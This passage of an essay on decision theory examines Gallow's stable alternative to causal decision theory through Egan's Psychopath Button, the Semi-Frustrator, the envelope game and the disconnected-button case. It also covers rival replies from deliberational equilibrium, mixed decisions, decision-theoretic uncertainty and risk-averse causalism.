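An orthodox causalist can object that extra doors shouldn't make Paul think he is less likely to press. Paul could still give pressing a 50% chance and divide the rest among the doors. That is a sensible way to forecast, and it removes the reversal, but it is an addition to CDT. CDT's advice also still changes later in the example.

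Gallow's 2022 example, Fortunate Prediction, makes the same point without the instability. Boxes F and F* are duplicates, each containing $50 if an 80% reliable predictor expected you to take either of them, while G contains $60 if the predictor expected you to take G. If you give each available option equal probability, G beats F 30 to 25 when F* is missing, but F beats G 30 to 24 when F* is present. This reversal involves no cycle, so No New Cycles doesn't justify it.

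### Choosing an option that another always beats

Most causalists will see a problem with the ranking rule. When Paul follows it and pays to press a button, he takes an option that does worse than the free button whether or not he is a psychopath. The free button causally dominates the one he pays for, meaning that it does better in every state. Causalists normally treat causal dominance as decisive, and it is their reason for taking the extra $10 in Newcomb's problem.

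Gallow discusses the drawback using the Semi-Frustrator, a case that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised as a counterexample to causal dominance. You point to a black box or a white box and receive its contents. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box she expected you not to point to. If you point with your left hand, her prediction is certain to be right. If you point with your right hand, it is right only half the time, but you pay a small fee, say $1.

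Pointing left-handed gets you nothing, while pointing right-handed gets you $49 on average. Yet in either state, you would do $1 better by pointing to the same box with your left hand. You therefore prefer using your right hand on one box to using your left on the other with strength 98, but you prefer using your left hand to using your right on the same box with strength only 2. These preferences form a cycle, and the stronger ones override the weaker ones, so the theory permits pointing to either box with your right hand and forbids using your left.

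Gallow finds this verdict intuitive. Anyone who points left-handed will be certain that pointing to the other box would have been better, so every option is open to the complaint that something else beats it. But in the words of the 2020 paper, "Everyone's sin is no one's sin." Gallow compares the case to God offering you as many days in heaven as the number you name. Every answer is worse than some larger one, but that can't make every answer impermissible.

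The defence works better for the Semi-Frustrator than it would for Newcomb's problem, where taking the extra money leaves nothing to regret. But an onlooker who could see into the boxes would always tell you to use your left hand, just as Oliver would always beg you to take box M. Gallow can answer that the onlooker would also tell you which box to point to, and that the advice about hands is little use without that. But a causalist who accepts this answer can no longer say that you should choose one option over another just because an onlooker would always prefer it.

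## Objections from defenders of orthodox causal decision theory

Refusing to press isn't ratifiable, because once Paul has refused, pressing looks better by 4.5. An orthodox causalist can object that Gallow has abandoned the point of CDT, which was that you should do what you expect to bring about the best results. Under Gallow's theory, Paul must refuse even though, as he refuses, he expects pressing to turn out slightly better.

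The objection is right that refusing is unratifiable, but so is pressing, which falls short of refusing by 94.5 on the supposition that Paul presses. If an option had to be ratifiable to be rational, Paul would have no rational choice. Gallow notes that William Harper accepted this consequence for such decisions in 1986, but it leaves Paul without guidance and gives him no reason to press.

Gallow also thinks orthodox CDT does worse in this respect. CDT permits Paul to press as long as he expects to refuse, but he loses that permission as soon as he presses. Gallow holds that a permission you lose by acting on it was never a genuine permission.

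Arif Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, then Egan's cases don't either, and that they add nothing to the case against it. The comparison has some force, because in both problems the people who choose one option do worse on average. People who take box M in Newcomb's problem end up poorer than people who take L, and causalists accept that. People who press the button mostly die, while people who refuse mostly don't. If causalists don't count the first fact as a reason to take L, they can't count the second, by itself, as a reason to refuse.

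This undermines one source of the intuition, but not Gallow's reason for refusing to press. Benjamin Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, points out that deciding gives you news about the world in both kinds of case, but the news bears on which option is better only in Egan's kind. Gallow's formula includes only news that bears on which option is better, so a causalist can take M and still refuse to press. Ahmed's later argument from transitivity, in *Push the Button*, doesn't rely on the comparison with Newcomb's problem.

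### Letting deliberation settle

Other causalists think CDT needs no replacement because Paul shouldn't act on its first verdict. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, questions whether Paul could have the beliefs Egan gives him. If pressing were rational, and Paul knew he was rational, he would know he was going to press and could no longer be confident that he wasn't a psychopath. So Egan's charge that CDT endorses pressing applies only to someone who doesn't expect to follow CDT, or hasn't yet thought about what following it would reveal about him.

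Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have each developed accounts of where such reflection should end. Toby Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (2025) describes the process they share as a loop. Paul calculates the utilities, becomes more confident that he will choose whichever option has the higher utility, adjusts his probability of being a psychopath to match, and calculates again. This raises q, his probability of pressing, when q is below 1/22 and lowers it when q is above 1/22. If he adjusts gradually enough, q settles at 1/22, where his probability of being a psychopath is 1/11 and both options have a utility of 0.

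The accounts differ over what this resting point, or equilibrium, allows him to do:

- **Skyrms and Joyce** let the outcome depend on the probabilities you start with, which matters in decisions with several equilibria. The button has only one, so Paul will reach 1/22 from any starting point short of certainty. He then has nothing left to think about and may pick either option.
- **Arntzenius** ranks equilibria and, on Gallow's reading, counts an option as rational if it has some probability in one of the best. With only one equilibrium, both pressing and refusing qualify.

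Schwarz takes the related view that CDT should recommend a state of indecision rather than an act. In a case like Paul's, some chancy process below conscious reasoning may then produce the act.

None of these accounts requires Paul to refuse. On all of them, he makes no mistake if he presses, even though he is then 95% sure that he has killed himself. Solomon mentions that the equilibrium probabilities might also govern what a person does, in which case Paul would press about one time in 22. Pressing would then be rare but still not irrational, which conflicts with the judgment of Egan's readers.

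Ahmed has a different worry, which Schwarz reports and tries to answer. At the equilibrium, Paul is more than 95% confident that he will refuse, yet he is indifferent between refusing and pressing. He seems to be predicting his behaviour rather than deciding it. Schwarz compares him to an animal between two equally good stacks of hay, which could resolve to eat from one and be confident of doing so without preferring it. But the animal's resolution doesn't make the other stack more attractive, whereas if Paul resolved to refuse, q would drop below 1/22 and pressing would be better again. Schwarz also suggests that agents have less control over their acts in unstable decisions. This fits Paul better, but accepting it means conceding much of Ahmed's point.

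Saira Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, finds a similar limit in a newer theory of deliberation that Simon Huttegger developed to reconcile evidential and causal advice in Newcomb problems. Khan extends the theory to unstable decisions and shows that it can't yield a resolute answer under a plausible account of the "tickle", the inner clue to what you are about to do.

Orthodox CDT does require refusal in one situation. Even if Paul is certain he will refuse, he gives a 5% probability to being a psychopath. If dying would be more than 19 times as bad for him as a world without psychopaths would be good, that 5% is enough to make pressing the worse option. CDT then favours refusing at every value of q, and the instability disappears. Egan says Paul very strongly prefers living to dying, so a causalist can suggest that many readers are imagining stakes like these.

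This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the probability that Paul is a psychopath if he refuses. If that probability were 1%, dying would have to be more than 99 times as bad as the gain is good for the defence to work. A critic could restore the counterexample just by lowering the probability further. Gallow's verdict is much less sensitive to this probability, because the theory also takes into account the 95% probability that Paul is a psychopath if he presses.

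### What a mixed decision is worth

Gallow's main reply to the equilibrium accounts is in *Riches and Rationality*, where Chloe tries them before reaching her own theory. In the envelope game, she is torn between the envelopes when she is 7/8 likely to take X, the risky one. Each envelope then has an expected value of $20, so any mixture of the two seems to be worth $20 as well.

Erica points out that someone who actually took X seven times in eight would average only $11.25, because the $100 is usually missing when they take X. To get $20, Chloe has to ignore the connection between her choice and the envelope's contents. Erica says Chloe is pretending to be unpredictable when she knows that she isn't.

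Plommer finds the same error in Arntzenius's calculations and illustrates it with a bet on pets. Suppose you know that Tom and Tim are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat would be fair, and so would a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose, although each bet looked fair by itself.

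Paul's equilibrium has the same flaw. Suppose he makes what Arntzenius calls a mixed decision, choosing a probability for each act instead of choosing an act, and gives pressing a probability of 1/22. Since both acts have a utility of 0 at that point, the mixture seems to be worth 0 too. But if he does press, he is probably a psychopath, so the mixture is really worth

(1/22) × (−94.5) + (21/22) × 0 ≈ −4.3

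Paul would do better than the mixed decision by always refusing, which is worth 0. If his chance of being a psychopath stayed at 1/11, he would also do better by always pressing, because pressing would then be worth 0 too. This comparison doesn't assume that Paul's choice changes whether he is a psychopath, so a causalist can't dismiss it as managing the news. Once Paul has made the mixed decision, either pure option looks better, even though the mixed decision was supposed to leave him with nothing to regret.

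One could answer that being a psychopath is correlated with Paul's mixed decision, not with the act that results from it. Chloe makes this kind of argument when she suggests that the predictor might foresee her strategy but not how the "dice" in her head will land. Erica replies that, under the rules of the game, the predictions are reliable about the choice itself. Egan's description supports the same reply, since Paul's belief is about who would press the button.

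Gallow's reply works well against mixed decisions, but less well against someone who treats 1/22 only as a description of Paul's beliefs, because that person doesn't have to put a value on the mixture. Plommer rejects Arntzenius's proposal but tentatively accepts Joyce's, which involves similar deliberation but justifies it differently. The remaining objection to Joyce is that if Paul picks pressing, its utility falls from 0 to −94.5 as soon as he learns what he has picked. Paul could have foreseen this before picking, and Gallow thinks he should already have taken such foreseeable evidence into account.

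### What stable advice costs

A more serious difficulty for Gallow's theory comes from Gallow's own work on the Sure Thing Principle. The weaker of the principle's two versions applies to a yes-or-no question whose answer your choice can't affect. If two options would lead to exactly the same outcome if the answer is no, you should rank them as you would if you knew the answer was yes. Orthodox CDT satisfies this principle, but Gallow's theory violates it, as a modified version of the Psychopath Button case shows.

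Suppose an engineer tried to predict what Paul would do, and disconnected the button if she expected him to press. There is a 96% chance that the button is disconnected if he presses, but it is certainly connected if he refuses. With a disconnected button, nothing happens whatever he does. With a connected one, everything is as before. The improvement news is now

I_press(press, refrain) = 0.04 × (−94.5) = −3.78

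I_refrain(refrain, press) = −4.5

Under Gallow's theory, Paul should press because pressing carries the milder bad news. Yet his choice makes a difference only if the button is connected, and if he knew that it was, he should refuse, by the same margin of 90 as in the original case.

Gallow couldn't avoid this uncomfortable result by repairing a detail of the formula, because no stable theory that meets two conditions satisfies even the weak principle. Gallow calls a theory stable if its verdicts depend only on how good each option is in each state and how probable each state is given each option, and not on your option probabilities. The proof's first condition is that people who are neutral about risk treat an expected $50 like a certain $50. The second is that you can ignore an option if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative.

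A step in the proof shows why the principle conflicts with the verdict on the button in particular. Suppose a stable theory satisfied the principle, and take the values you would expect from your options if you had chosen a particular one. Multiplying all those values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, couldn't change the theory's verdict. If Paul has chosen to press, he expects −94.5 from pressing and 0 from refusing, which can be rescaled to 0 and 1. If he has chosen to refuse, he expects 4.5 from pressing and 0 from refusing, which can be rescaled to 1 and 0. The options are now mirror images, so the theory would have to treat them as equally rational. It couldn't take into account that the shortfall is 94.5 if he presses and only 4.5 if he refuses, which is Gallow's whole reason for refusing.

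The objection therefore counts against the theory, and against any stable theory that tries to reach the same verdict by comparing shortfalls. But few of the theory's opponents can use it. EDT also violates the principle because it is stable, and Gallow adds that the accounts of Skyrms, Joyce and Arntzenius violate it too. The only causalists who can keep the principle are those who accept CDT's changing advice as it stands.

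Defenders of orthodox CDT also have to accept odd verdicts, as in Gallow's example of three doors. Door P holds $100, and door X will certainly lose you $100. Door Q holds $101 if an infallible predictor expected you to choose X, and otherwise nothing. If you are currently confident enough that you will choose X, CDT requires you to choose Q, although you know that Q is empty unless you choose X. If X is removed, CDT requires you to choose P. Gallow regards avoiding verdicts like this as a main reason to want stable advice. Whether that is worth giving up the principle depends on which oddity one judges to be worse, and the disconnected button seems at least as odd as the doors.

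### Explaining the intuition away

Egan's argument relies on the intuition that pressing the button is irrational. A causalist can grant that people have this intuition but explain it in a way that doesn't threaten CDT.

William MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, starts from the idea that people should allow for uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. He argues that this explains why people side with CDT about the Smoking Lesion but against it about the button, and that it supports the causal approach overall. To illustrate with the figures used here, when q is 1%, pressing is better by 3.51 according to CDT but worse by 94.5 according to EDT. If the two numbers are comparable, Paul should refuse as long as he thinks there is at least a 4% chance that EDT is right. He could therefore sensibly refuse even if he were nearly certain of CDT,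 although this is advice for someone in doubt and doesn't settle which theory is true.

Solomon thinks the intuition may come from aversion to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which people can be cautious about utility itself, as well as about money. For a gamble with two outcomes, you start from the worse outcome and add the difference between the two, multiplied by a reduced version of the probability of getting the better one. Solomon reduces the probability by squaring it. If Paul is sure that he will refuse, he has a 95% chance of not being a psychopath, so the risk-weighted utility of pressing is

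−100 + 110 × 0.95² ≈ −0.7

where ordinary CDT gives +4.5. (Solomon's own stakes are ten times larger, with the same result.) Pressing gets worse as q rises, so refusing is ahead throughout. Paul then has a ratifiable option, which Gallow's theory can't offer him.

Solomon doesn't take a position on whether this kind of caution is rational, because causalists can respond either way. They can adopt a risk-averse CDT and refuse if it is rational, or treat the intuition as another example of a familiar error if it isn't. The economist Maurice Allais described the familiar case. Many people prefer a certain prize to a gamble that offers a 10% chance of twice as much, an 89% chance of the same prize and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of the double prize to an 11% chance of the single one. Holding both preferences is inconsistent with standard expected utility theory,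 and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational.

The proposal explains the intuition well for some figures, but a small change in them can undo the explanation. If Paul's chance of being a psychopath given that he refused were 4% instead of 5%, the risk-weighted utility of pressing would start at about +1.4 and the instability would return. Greater caution would remove it again. Solomon rightly points out that any sensible theory must allow Paul to press when the danger is small enough. But people who find pressing absurd seem to be responding to the 95% chance that he is a psychopath if he presses, not to the difference between 4% and 5%.

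Risk aversion also doesn't answer Gallow's complaint about changing advice. Solomon accepts that it can't help in the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, where both cities are equally risky, and favours letting deliberation settle in that case. It can't help in the lopsided version Gallow uses either, because both cities have the same two possible outcomes, living or dying. Even a very cautious traveller will prefer whichever city currently offers the better chance of survival, so her preference will switch at the same point as a risk-neutral traveller's.
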